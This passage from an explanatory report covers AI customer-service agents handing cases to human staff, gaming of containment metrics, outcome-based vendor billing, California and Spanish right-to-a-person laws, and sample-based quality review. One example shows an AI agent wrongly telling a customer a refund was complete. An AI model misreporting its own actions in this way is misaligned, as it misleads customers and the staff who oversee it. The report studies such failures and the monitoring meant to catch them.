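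Pay may have contributed to the difference. Alibaba paid representatives a fee per chat and, for ineligible chats, multiplied it by a quality bonus. Wang and colleagues mention no such bonus for eligible chats, where the fee was the same whether the AI agent or the representative finished the chat. If there was none, representatives earned less per hour placating angry customers than doing other work. The same pay terms applied to technical escalations, so pay alone cannot explain the difference, but those chats were quicker to finish.

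The person who takes over may also be unable to repair some of the damage. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a scripted shopping chatbot, which varied how much false product information participants received and whether a human then stepped in. In the second experiment, with 364 participants, human help eased frustration at not getting a useful answer but did not significantly reduce the discomfort of having relied on a source that turned out to be wrong. The participants were responding to a scenario and had no order of their own at stake, so real customers might be easier or harder to win back with a refund.

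All this favours taking over earlier, and the timing depends mostly on how the firm sets its triggers. The size of the benefit is uncertain because nobody has varied the timing at random. A firm could test this quite easily by making its distress alarm more sensitive in a random half of chats, then comparing repeat contacts and ratings between the two halves, including chats in which no alarm fired. The test would also show how much extra work needless escalations cause.

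### What a handoff has to carry

One of Wang and colleagues' example chats shows what a representative needs to know. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent apologised, checked the refund and replied that it had gone through successfully. After a representative took over, the customer asked where the money was, and the representative asked whether an order number was correct. The customer confirmed it and stated the amount again. The representative then explained that the customer had not claimed a service fee, and refunded the rest.

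The records already contained the answer. The representative needed the handoff to include the order number, the two amounts and the fact that the AI agent had wrongly told the customer that nothing was missing. The last item is the easiest to leave out, and without it a representative may well repeat the agent's check and give the same wrong answer.

Commercial systems pass on a lot of raw information. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, can send the representative the full conversation, the topics the customer raised, the customer's most recent phrases and any data the agent has collected, such as a store location. The firm can also add an optional private note to the representative. If two topics store data under similar names, the system keeps only the most recent value. If a customer asks about two orders, the representative could therefore see only the second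 order number filled in and have to find the first in the transcript.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a fuller minimum for AI agents in general:

- the original request, word for word
- what the agent has done, what it tried without success, and how things stand now
- which condition caused the escalation, with the evidence for it
- the saved state of the work, so that it can resume without starting again
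- a suggested next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion

In the refund case, the second item would have included the mistaken check. The third item is useful because a representative should start the conversation differently with a customer who has lost patience than with one whose request the system could not handle.

The value of such a record is easier to measure in software, where a test can show whether the work succeeded. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an AI agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had other agents finish the work. Every successor received the half-edited code. Some also received notes, and others also received the first agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results up to that point. One of the three successor models took a median of 99 logged steps with the code alone, 53 to 55 with notes, and 41 with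 the trajectory. Across all three models, the extra context cut steps by 20% to 59%.

The handover information made less difference to the results. Successors with the trajectory solved 6 to 15 percentage points more tasks than those with the code alone, but for two of the three models the gain from notes was small enough to be chance. The successors could mostly work out what had happened, but doing so took extra work. It took the most work when the first agent had already failed a test and started to respond, because the files did not show what had failed or why the agent had made its latest change. People who receive escalated cases are usually in the same position.

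However, more context can lead to worse results. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a cheap model starts a programming task and a stronger one finishes it. With the Claude models tested, the cheap model alone solved 61% of tasks and the strong one alone solved 79%. When the strong model took over with the cheap model's full trajectory, it solved 69%. When it received only the edited files and the original task, it solved 72%. With a pair of GPT models the difference was much larger, at 68% with the trajectory and 80% without it.

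The pattern reversed when a strong model handed over to a weak one: the weak model did better with the trajectory than without it. This is probably because a record helps when the model that wrote it reasoned better than the reader would have, and otherwise leads the reader to repeat the writer's mistakes. The full trajectory may have helped in KC and Budathoki's study because their models were closer in ability. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements over several turns, which is closer to customer service, a strong Claude model that took over with the full record recovered 86% of the quality gap. Ganz and colleagues did not test leaving out the record in that setting, but it would presumably have gone badly, since the record contained the requirements.

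A confident summary that names the wrong cause could mislead a human representative in the same way, though people and language models may respond differently. It seems sensible to separate facts and completed actions from the AI agent's diagnosis, and to present the diagnosis as something to check. KC and Budathoki did this with their notes, telling successors to treat them as historical evidence and verify them against the code.

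Length limits people more than models. In the *Handoff Debt* experiment, the median opening prompt was 87,000 characters long with a full trajectory and about 10,000 with notes. A model can read either in moments. Representatives who took over chats at Taobao answered each message in about 20 seconds on average, often with other chats open, so they need a summary of a few lines, with the full record available to consult.

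Sometimes the AI agent needs only one fact from a person and can keep handling the case. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a customer who has two orders and asks to cancel one without making clear which. Their protocol lets the agent ask a representative a question, with a choice of answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. This takes much less of the representative's time than a takeover, and the customer doesn't have to deal with someone new. But the default needs to be chosen carefully, because a busy representative will often let it apply. In this example, a safe default would be to ask the customer which order they meant, since a cancelled order may be hard to restore.

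### Whether the recipient has understood

A complete handoff note does little for a representative who skims it. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, looked at the documentation of three products that pass cases from AI agents to people: Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce. All three hand over the conversation or a summary of it, but Zhu and colleagues found no step in any of them that tests whether the recipient has understood the case. Shahid and colleagues' protocol goes a little further because the system reassigns the work only after the recipient accepts it, but people can accept a case they have misread.

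Hospitals have more experience with this problem, because doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. Many use a checklist called I-PASS. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and warns of what might go wrong. The arriving doctor then summarises it all back. A study of nine children's hospitals found 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable injuries after they introduced I-PASS together with training and supervision, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from summarising back.

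Without a routine that requires it, people taking over rarely summarise back what they have been told. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, ran a simulated Friday evening handover with 30 doctors in Geneva. Every doctor asked questions about the patients, but only one summarised anything back, for one patient. When the doctors later handed over to a colleague, they passed on 52% of the information that a panel of three senior doctors considered essential, and most of what they said was not on the panel's list. Doctors with more experience did no better. The panel's list is a matter of judgement, but the gap is large.

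Training can quickly make receiving doctors more likely to summarize a handover. In *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed handovers in a Sudanese hospital unit before and after two weeks of short daily training sessions. The receiving doctor gave a summary in 67% of handovers before the training and 96% afterwards. They recorded only whether the doctor gave a summary, and did not measure its accuracy or any effect on patients.

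A contact centre could do something similar with one message. The representative in the refund case might have opened with "You paid 653, received 598 and are asking about the missing 55. Is that right?" The customer can correct a misunderstanding at once, and learns that there is no need to start again. But the customer can only correct mistakes that he or she knows about. If the AI agent has promised a refund that the policy doesn't allow, the representative may summarise the promise accurately and the customer may confirm it, without either noticing that the promise was wrong. Zhu and colleagues caution that a successful summary does not prove full understanding, and suggest also asking recipients to apply what they have learned and to name what is still unresolved. That would take too long for a missing parcel, but it might be worthwhile for a fraud case that will run for weeks.

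### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Firms must also decide who receives escalated cases. At Taobao, the same people supervised the AI agent and handled ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues compare this with a specialist arrangement, in which some representatives only supervise the AI agent and take over its chats, while others handle chats ineligible for the AI agent from start to finish. Specialists could watch more closely and step in before a customer lost patience. But they would spend their days with customers the AI agent had already failed to help, which is exhausting, and they might lose touch with ordinary customer problems.

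The experiment tested only the mixed role, so there is no data to support using specialists instead. The evidence for mixing is the small improvement in ineligible chats. Wang and colleagues attribute it to attention, because supervising representatives switched away from these chats less often. They spent about six seconds less away per chat, compared with an average of over 200 seconds, and it is hard to say whether that was enough to raise ratings.

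Whether the mixed role pays off depends on how much work the AI agent does. Let s be the share of chats eligible for it. If the effects per chat stayed as they were in the experiment, the loss on eligible chats would equal the gain on the others when

0.412 × s = 0.091 × (1 − s)

which gives s ≈ 18%. At Taobao's 5.8%, the gain was larger. At a firm where half of all chats are eligible, the loss would be over four times the gain. The effects would surely not stay constant, since a representative with more of the routine work taken away might improve further, and newer AI agents are likely to annoy fewer customers. Still, a result from a system that handled one chat in seventeen is weak support for mixed roles where AI handles most of them.

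The risk of losing skills is difficult to judge because the experiment lasted only 17 days. The closest evidence comes from doctors who use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured performance without AI after a period of using it. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

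Unlike the Polish study, a Norwegian trial found no significant change in experienced doctors' detection rates. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. The margin of error for this group extends down to roughly 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline almost as large as the Polish one. Less experienced doctors found more growths while using the AI, but they kept no significant gain after it was removed.

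The comparison with customer service is also inexact. These doctors still performed every procedure themselves, with software pointing things out. A specialist supervisor would stop handling whole cases, which is a much greater loss of practice, and a newcomer hired straight into the role would never have had that practice. Rotating people between supervision and ordinary chats would be an easy precaution. Each person would have periods of undivided attention to the AI agent and would stay in practice at the work they may have to take over.

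## Customers who ask for a person, and firms' reasons to resist

A customer who asks for a person is often reporting a problem that the firm's escalation triggers have missed. The AI agent can read the carrier's record that a parcel arrived, but only the customer knows that it isn't there, that the neighbours don't have it, and that it contains medicine needed tomorrow. Whether to escalate depends on how likely the AI agent is to be wrong and how great the loss would be if it is, and customers often have more information about both than the system does.

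### Which faults customers notice

Customers are good at noticing that their problem is still unsolved or that the conversation is repeating itself. According to Eric Keller, an analyst at Gartner (2026), people tend to avoid chatbots that have misunderstood their issue, given them generic information or made it harder to reach a person. Customers can notice all of these faults during the chat.

A confident false answer is much harder to notice. A customer who believes a wrong refund deadline has no reason to ask for a person. Customers do notice some errors in their favour, such as a refund paid twice, but few will ask for a representative to return the money. The person in the chat may even welcome an error that harms someone else. For example, a fraudster who persuades the AI agent to change the email address on another person's account will not report the change.

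As a trigger for escalation, a request for a person probably has good recall for unsolved problems and almost none for false answers that the customer believes. Its precision is uncertain because many customers prefer people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis, quotes a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Customers who ask for a person in their first message have not yet detected any fault, though they may already know that their problem is unusual.

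### How giving up can count as success

Each escalation takes up a representative's time, and many firms judge their AI agent by its containment rate, the share of chats that never reach a person. This rate goes up even when a customer tries to reach a person and fails. Suppose that 70 of 100 chats never reach a person, so the containment rate is 70%. If 15 of those 70 customers gave up and another 10 came back about the same problem within a week, the AI agent solved the problem in at most 45 chats. The true number may be lower, because some of those 45 customers may have left with a false answer.

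Now suppose the firm moves the option to speak to a person two menus deeper, and ten of the 30 customers who would have reached a representative give up instead. Containment rises to 80% and the firm saves £40, at £4 per case, although the AI agent has solved no more problems and ten fewer customers have received help. The firm has to pay for a second contact when a customer comes back, but customers who give up cost the service department nothing. Any business the firm loses as a result appears in another department's figures, if at all.

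Managers have reasons to prefer the flattering number. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service leaders in October 2025, 91% reported pressure from executives to implement AI. In another release, Gartner reported that 31% of service leaders had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027. Some firms have had to reverse such layoffs. A manager who has promised savings from layoffs will not want to find that 25 of the 70 contained chats failed.

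### What vendors bill as a resolution

Many firms buy their AI agent from a vendor that charges by results, so the vendor's definition of a result matters. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation in which its agent, Fin, achieves an "outcome", usually a resolution. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, customers confirm a resolution by replying with something like "Ok thanks", and Intercom assumes one if they leave after Fin's answer without asking for more help. Sher acknowledges that this includes customers who are frustrated with the answer and leave. Intercom does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and escalates.

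Intercom normally doesn't charge a firm for a conversation in which the customer asks for a person. But a firm can set Fin to collect information before a handoff, and if a customer who asks for a person goes quiet without supplying it, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. When Fin runs on another company's customer service software, a conversation with such a request counts as unresolved and is free, according to Fin's pricing page. The reason for the difference is unclear.

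Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but the rule as written does not cover a customer who starts a new one. In the example of 100 chats, assuming Fin gave an answer in all 70 contained ones, the bill would be $69.30 if the ten returning customers opened new chats, or $59.40 if they went back to the old ones. That is $1.54 or $1.32 for each of the 45 problems solved.

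Other vendors use different waiting periods and checks. SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, waits 24 hours after the AI agent's last reply and then bills for assumed resolutions as well as confirmed ones. Zendesk, one of Intercom's main competitors, waits 72 hours and then has a language model evaluate the conversation. If the model judges that the customer got a satisfactory resolution, Zendesk calls the resolution "verified", and otherwise only "contained". This is an improvement, because a transcript often shows whether a customer was satisfied or gave up. But the model has only the text, so it can't detect that a parcel never arrived, and a customer who returns on day five is too late to change the count. Zendesk concedes that definitions of resolution vary wildly across the market, so a buyer can't compare two vendors' resolution rates without checking how each defines the term.

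In Stripe's interview *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's staff argue that charging for outcomes ties the company's income to its clients' success, and that clients can check what Fin resolved. The argument has some force, because a vendor that charges per conversation earns as much from failures as from successes, while Intercom usually earns nothing when a customer insists on a person. But Intercom earns the same 99 cents from a customer who gave up as from one Fin helped, and clients can tell the two apart only by reading the chats in which the customer stopped replying.

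### The gatekeeper's choice

Long before AI agents, Shumsky and Pinker studied a closely related problem in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (2003). They modelled a first-level worker, the gatekeeper, who diagnoses each customer's problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist, as family doctors and technical helplines do. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems, so the firm wants the gatekeeper to attempt the simple cases and refer the rest.

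A simplified version shows where the line falls. Let g be the cost of the gatekeeper's attempt, c the cost of the specialist's time, m the harm that a failed attempt does to the customer, and f the chance that the attempt succeeds. Referring the customer straight away costs c. An attempt costs g, and if it fails, the customer has suffered the harm and still needs the specialist, so its average cost is g + (1 − f)(c + m). The attempt is worthwhile when

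f > (g + m)/(c + m)

If an attempt costs £1, a specialist costs £4 and a failure does £2 of harm, the gatekeeper should attempt cases with at least a 50% chance of success.

The firm cannot simply order gatekeepers to follow this rule, because only the gatekeepers can see how hard each case is. It has to influence them through pay, and simple pay schemes distort their decisions about which cases to refer. A gatekeeper who earns a fee for every customer seen gains by referring doubtful cases, since a referral is usually quicker than an attempt at treatment. If the gatekeeper is paid only for successful treatment, a referral earns nothing, so even a case with a 10% chance of success is worth a try. Workload can also affect referrals. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2020), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, found in a maternity hospital's records that midwives referred more of the complicated cases to doctors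 when they had more patients each.

Much of this conflict disappears when the gatekeeper is software. An AI agent earns no wages, and the firm can read every message and set the referral rate directly. The pay problem remains if the vendor charges per resolution, because the vendor is then paid like a gatekeeper who is rewarded for successful treatment, except that some failures also count as successes.

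The conflict between the firm and the customer also remains, and it may get worse. The customer knows whether the problem is solved, the firm decides how hard it is to reach a person, and they have different things to lose. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (2004) analyses a similar case in medicine, in which a gatekeeper must pay for any treatment out of a fixed fee, as when an insurer acts as its own gatekeeper. The incentive to economise can then be too strong. A retailer that already has the customer's money and runs its own support is in much the same position.

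The simplified model shows how far this could go. Suppose a firm ignores harm to customers, and let q be the share of customers who give up after the AI agent fails to help them. Sending a completely hopeless case to the AI agent first costs the firm g + (1 − q)c, because only those who persist ever reach a representative. That is cheaper than c whenever

q > g/c

If an attempt by the AI agent costs £1 and a representative costs £4, the break-even point is 25%. In the example of 100 chats, the AI agent failed 55 customers, counting the 30 who reached a person, and 15 of the 55 (27%) gave up. The firm would therefore save a little money by sending people to an AI agent that it knew could not help them. If an attempt costs only 20p, the break-even point falls to 5%, so cheaper AI makes it more tempting to put the AI agent between customers and representatives.

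Lost business can reverse this result. At £1 per attempt, the saving disappears if each customer who gives up costs the firm more than 33p in future profit. At 20p per attempt, the threshold is £3.27. A shop whose customers can easily go elsewhere will usually lose more than that, but an electricity supplier whose customers have signed a two-year contract may not.

### Legal rights in California and Spain

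Two jurisdictions have decided not to leave this to competition. On 28 September 2026 California's governor signed AB 1609 (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue when they deal with people whose account address is in California. Bills signed in 2026 become law on 1 January 2027, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *Status Report* (2026).

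During regular business hours, such a business must give customers a simple way to request a person on every platform where it provides customer service, through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer with a representative within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. The 15 minutes start when the customer makes the request, so they include any time an AI agent spends collecting details first. After the connection, the firm must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. Emails, web forms and voicemail are exempt from the 15-minute rule.

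The business may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but the text does not specify whether every unanswered request is a separate violation. A firm also satisfies the good-faith requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, which gives it a fairly easy defence. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), would have required firms to run a complaints process for customers who could not reach a person. The final law has no such process, so prosecutors will have to learn of failures another way.

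Spain passed a stricter law nine months earlier. *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), published in Spain's official gazette, bans firms from using only automated systems for customer service. Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in the interaction. If they are dissatisfied with that person, they can ask for a supervisor, who must take over in the same conversation or, if that takes more than three minutes, contact them the same working day. Firms may not end a call because the wait is too long.

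| | California | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Annual revenue above $500 million | At least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million; basic services of any size |
| Time to reach a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Under three minutes for 95% of requests |
| Proof | A good-faith effort is enough | The firm must prove that it complied |
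| Outside check | None required | Annual audit, published on the firm's website |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation | Sanctions under general consumer law |

Basic services include water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecommunications and finance. Telecommunications and finance each have their own rules, which take precedence, and financial firms are exempt from the audit. The three-minute rule is ambiguous because it requires firms to answer 95% of requests in under three minutes "on average". A firm might argue that quick answers on quiet evenings make up for long waits on Monday mornings.

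The audit is probably the most important difference. Auditors must check that each of the firm's published measurements is within 5% of the true value, and a firm that has to publish how quickly it answers requests for a person cannot use its containment rate to conceal slow answers. According to Monlex (2026), a Spanish law firm, companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply. The Californian law starts four days later, so there is no evidence yet on how well either law works.

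### What industry groups objected to

A coalition of about twenty industry groups opposed the Californian bill in a May letter, CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), and again in June. The bill originally allowed five minutes to reach a person and ten minutes of waiting in total, limits that the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also criticised as too rigid. Legislators had extended the limits by May, but the coalition still objected to having any. It argued that representatives under time pressure would rush identity checks and let fraudsters through. In its June letter, CalChamber added that firms might have to staff for peak demand at all times and would find it harder to put urgent cases ahead of routine ones.

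The final text meets several of these objections. It allows appointments, excuses failures caused by outages and emergencies, and exempts free services and lines that serve only other businesses. In *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), the Business Software Alliance was still objecting in late August to the bill's effect on business software. The coalition also asked that the duty apply only after a chatbot had tried and failed to help, but the final text omits this condition. It would have left the firm's own software to judge whether it had failed.

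The May letter also claims that businesses have no incentive to make customers wait longer than necessary, because they don't want dissatisfied customers. Yet the same letter asks legislators to exclude prospective customers because they can go to a competitor, whereas existing customers can get support from only one source. A firm can therefore keep existing customers waiting with the least risk. The bill's sponsor also had an interest in the outcome, as it was a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that would like firms to employ more representatives.

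### How unconditional the right should be

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March, and 87% said that companies using generative AI must provide access to a person, although 50% said such AI made their interactions easier. Those unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. In their most recent service interaction, 49% of customers would have been willing to use a company's chatbot, but only 7% had used one. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Respondents give up nothing by calling access to a person essential, so the 87% is weak evidence of what customers would pay for. But the other answers suggest that a firm that blocks access to a person may also lose users for its AI agent.

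The obvious cost is staff time. If a firm has 100,000 chats a month and making it easier to reach a person sends another 5% of them to staff, the firm pays for 5,000 more cases, or £20,000 a month at £4 each. Some of these customers would otherwise have contacted the firm again, so the net cost is lower.

Queues are a more serious problem, because needless requests delay customers with urgent ones. In the simplest queueing model, with one representative and random arrivals, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average handling time, where u is the share of time the representative is busy. When the representative is busy 80% of the time, customers wait four handling times on average. If requests rise by an eighth, the representative is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to nine handling times. Large teams have much shorter waits, since someone is usually free, but their waits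 also rise steeply as spare capacity runs out.

Some customers will misuse a right to talk to a person. A customer whom the AI agent has correctly refused a refund may demand a person, hoping for a softer answer, and a fraudster may find a tired representative easier to persuade than software. The right does not have to include a different decision, so firms can deal with much of this misuse by holding representatives to the same refund limits and identity checks as the AI agent.

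Most of the objections are about deadlines, and a firm can grant every request without answering all of them equally fast. It could connect a customer waiting for medicine at once, offer a callback to one asking about a voucher, and let the AI agent keep working on either case in the meantime. Spain's three-minute limit leaves little room for this sorting, while California's 15-minute limit leaves plenty, perhaps too much. In the survey of 594 consumers, fewer than a quarter would have waited more than five minutes for a person, so a firm could comply with California's rule and still lose most of those who asked. The Taobao evidence on late takeovers also suggests that a representative who arrives after a long wait will have a harder job.

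An unconditional right to a person, with flexible timing, therefore seems better than making customers prove that the AI agent has failed, provided that long waits do not improve the firm's figures. A simple safeguard is to count every request for a person as an escalation, whether or not the customer reached one. If eight of the 15 customers who gave up in the earlier example had asked for a person first, the containment rate would fall from 70% to 62%, and hiding the button after a request would not raise it. The other seven, who left without asking, would still count as contained, as would anyone who believed a false answer. Someone has to read chats without complaints to find these customers.

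## What a random sample can and cannot show

The simplest way to find customers who left with a false answer is to read finished conversations picked at random. Every conversation then has the same chance of review, so the fault rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in all conversations. A few thousand reviews give a good estimate, but finding a rare fault through random review is slow.

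### How much contact centres review

Articles on quality monitoring often put the share of reviewed calls at 1% to 3%. TechCentral's *Contact centres* (2022), which the software company CallMiner paid for, gives this range. Call Centre Helper's *Call Centre Quality Monitoring Guide 2026* (2026) repeats it without a source, in a guest post from another vendor, Capacity. Both vendors sell alternatives to manual review, so they benefit from a low figure. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* puts the share below 5% without citing a survey. Vonage, which also sells call-centre software, considers 1% to 4% acceptable but says there is no definitive standard. The highest of the common figures, 8% to 12%, appears in LeadAdvisors' *AI-Assisted Call QA* (2026), which credits it to Call Centre Helper.

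Surveys with a stated method are less precise about the share of calls reviewed. MaxContact's *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Conduct Risk Report* (2026) surveyed 285 managers and directors at British contact centres regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority, and found that 49.5% sampled calls manually and 46.7% had AI review every call. The published results don't give the share of calls that the manual samplers reviewed. Call Centre Helper's *54% Discover Compliance Breach Outside Routine QA Reviews* reports that MaxContact published the results alongside a new automated review product. Simply Contact's *AI Quality Assurance for Contact Centers* cites a 2024 survey of 500 British managers in which 53.2% assessed 30% of their calls or less, but that range is too wide to be much help in estimating the typical share.

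Polls of how many calls firms review per representative are old and inconsistent. *Only 4% of Contact Centres do not Monitor Call Quality* (Robinson, 2012) reports a 2012 reader poll with 530 votes, in which 28% of respondents monitored more than 15 calls per representative each month. *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* (Robinson) reports that only 14% of 115 people at a webinar a year later monitored more than ten. Practice is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the two polls probably reached different kinds of firms.

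Government auditors have better figures, because they work from records. *Data Used to Report Toll-Free Telephone Quality Are Reliable* (2006), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that central reviewers at the IRS, the American tax authority, judged the accuracy of 32,527 out of 26 million helpline calls about tax accounts in the 2005 financial year, or about one in 800. (The IRS counts each leg of a transferred call separately.) The Social Security Administration expects managers to listen to at least three calls per employee each month. According to *Controls over the Social Security Administration's National 800-number Service* (2023), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, managers observed 103,919 calls between March 2020 and June 2021. Employees answered about 58 million calls in the two years from April 2020. At those rates, managers heard roughly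 0.3% of calls.

Staffing figures also suggest that the vendors' 1% to 3% is plausible for manual review, though nobody seems to have measured it properly. COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022), from a consultancy that sets standards for the industry, reports that outsourced centres typically have two quality staff per 100 frontline staff. Voxjar's *Call Center QA Sampling* estimates that each month a full-time reviewer completes 315 evaluations and a representative takes 500 calls. These figures imply about six reviews per representative each month, or 1.3% of calls.

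### Why the number of reviews matters more than the share

A share of 1% sounds alarming, but the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of reviews. If a fraction p of conversations contain a fault and the firm reviews n of them at random, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The firm in the earlier example reviews 2,000 of its 100,000 monthly conversations. If 5% contain a fault, the margin of error is just under one percentage point, so the firm will usually get an estimate between 4% and 6%. The margin would be almost the same if the firm reviewed 2,000 out of ten million conversations. A small firm that reviewed the same 2% of its 1,000 conversations would read only 20, and its margin would be almost ten points.

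The IRS sample of one call in 800 put accuracy on account calls at 91.5%. With 32,527 reviews, the formula gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Rosage's *The Evolution of IRS Telephone Quality Measures* reports the same margin for a similar figure from 2003.

This margin covers only the chance error from checking a sample of calls instead of all of them. Before the 2004 financial year, the IRS marked a whole call as incorrect for any procedural slip, such as a representative forgetting to give an identification number. By that standard, 68% of account calls in 2003 were correct. When Rosage's colleagues counted only whether the taxpayer got the right answer, the figure was 88%. Changing the definition of a fault moved the result by about 65 times the sampling margin. Reviewers' mistakes add error that a larger sample does not remove.

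Estimates become much less precise when a firm divides its reviews among its staff. If 10% of a representative's conversations contain a fault, the chance that five random reviews find none is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A much better representative, with a fault rate of 2%, would have five clean reviews 90% of the time, so a clean month does little to distinguish the two. Bad months are also misleading. If 100 representatives all had a fault rate of 10%, about eight would show two or more faults in five reviews by chance, and their manager might well send them for retraining.

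Measuring improvement is harder still, because both the earlier and the later score contain sampling error. Voxjar assumes a representative's scores typically vary by 12 points from call to call on a 100-point scorecard. With 16 reviews a month, the monthly average would have to move by 8.7 points before a manager could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. A manager who coaches someone in week one and checks the score in week four is mostly seeing sampling error. Gartner's *A New Way to QA* (2024) also warns that reviewing a set number of calls per representative gives limited insight.

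This problem is smaller for a firm whose AI agent handles all the conversations, because all 2,000 reviews are about the same worker. But the agent may handle late parcels very well and bereavements poorly, and an overall fault rate would not show the difference.

### Sampling small groups more heavily

Suppose 500 of the firm's 100,000 monthly conversations concern a customer who has died. A simple random sample of 2,000 will include about ten of them. If the true fault rate in this group is 20%, an estimate from ten reviews will have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, which makes it useless.

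Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the conversations into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The firm could review 200 bereavement conversations and 1,800 of the other 99,500. The margin for bereavements would fall to about four points, and the margin for the other conversations would barely change. The bereavement margin is smaller than the formula gives because the firm would be reviewing 40% of that group, a share large enough to affect the margin.

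The firm must then weight each group by its true size. If reviewers find faults in 40 of the 200 bereavement conversations and 90 of the other 1,800, the overall rate is

0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 5% ≈ 5.1%

Dividing all 130 faults by 2,000 would give 6.5%, which is too high because the sample contains a much larger share of bereavement cases than the firm's actual traffic. Weighting the results corrects for this. The IRS draws a separate sample for each call site and type of question, then weights each site's result to calculate the national figure.

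Stratification helps only with groups the firm has thought to separate. If the AI agent makes mistakes mainly when customers mix two languages, and nobody has labelled those conversations, they get no extra reviews.

### Faults too rare to show up

Now suppose the AI agent gives one customer in 10,000 somebody else's address. This happens about ten times a month. The chance that a monthly sample of 2,000 contains at least one case is

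1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

So in most months the reviewers will see nothing wrong. The chance that they see at least one disclosure rises to 91% over a year, but by then the AI agent will have disclosed about 120 addresses.

A random sample contains, on average, the same share of a firm's faults as of its conversations, as Voxjar points out. A firm that reviews 2% of conversations will find about 2% of its privacy breaches. Almost all breaches fall outside a sample that small, so a manager who looks elsewhere should expect to find some. This makes one of MaxContact's headline results less impressive than it sounds. *Sampling isn't evidence* (2026) reports that 54% of managers surveyed had found a compliance breach or harm outside their routine sample, and presents this as a failure of sampling. The 42% who had never found one may not have looked.

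Vendors also exaggerate how easily a fault can escape sampling. LeadAdvisors warns that a fault in 3% to 5% of calls may never appear when a centre reviews 40 calls out of 500. One such sample would miss it 13% to 30% of the time, but three in a row would miss it less than 3% of the time. Sampling works well for a fault in one call out of 30, but badly for one in 10,000. Similarly, ContactBabel says that most of the benefit of coaching comes from the very best and worst calls, which a small random sample is unlikely to contain.

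A sample with no faults still provides some information. To find the highest fault rate that is reasonably compatible with n clean reviews, set the chance of seeing none to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no faults in a random sample of n conversations, the firm can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 2,000 clean reviews, the limit is 0.15%, which still allows up to 150 faulty conversations a month if the firm handles 100,000. If reviewers find one fault, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

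The firm would need about three million clean reviews to rule out a rate above one in a million. At 2,000 reviews a month, this would take 125 years. Even if the firm reviewed every conversation, it would need two and a half years to reach three million, and the AI agent would have to stay the same throughout. The reviews would take about 375 person-years at a quarter of an hour each. Human review cannot show that an AI agent's worst faults are as rare as one in a million, so a firm that needs such assurance has to get it another way, for example by preventing the AI agent from taking the action at all.

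### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

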